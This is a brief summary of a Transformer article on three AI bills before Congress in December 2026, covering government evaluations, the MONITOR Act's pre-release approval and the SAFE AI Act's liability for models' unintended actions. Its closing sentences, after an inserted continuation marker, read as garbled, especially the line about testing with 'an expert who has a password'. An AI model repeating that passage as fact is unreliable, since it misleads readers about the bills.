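Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three major proposals before Congress in early December 2026. All three would set up government evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, which makes capability central. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would add a test based on outcomes by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. This liability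 might not cover a customer who deliberately used a model to attack someone. Under any of the three, evaluators would have to decide whether to test a model with a novice who has a search engine or an expert who has a password.
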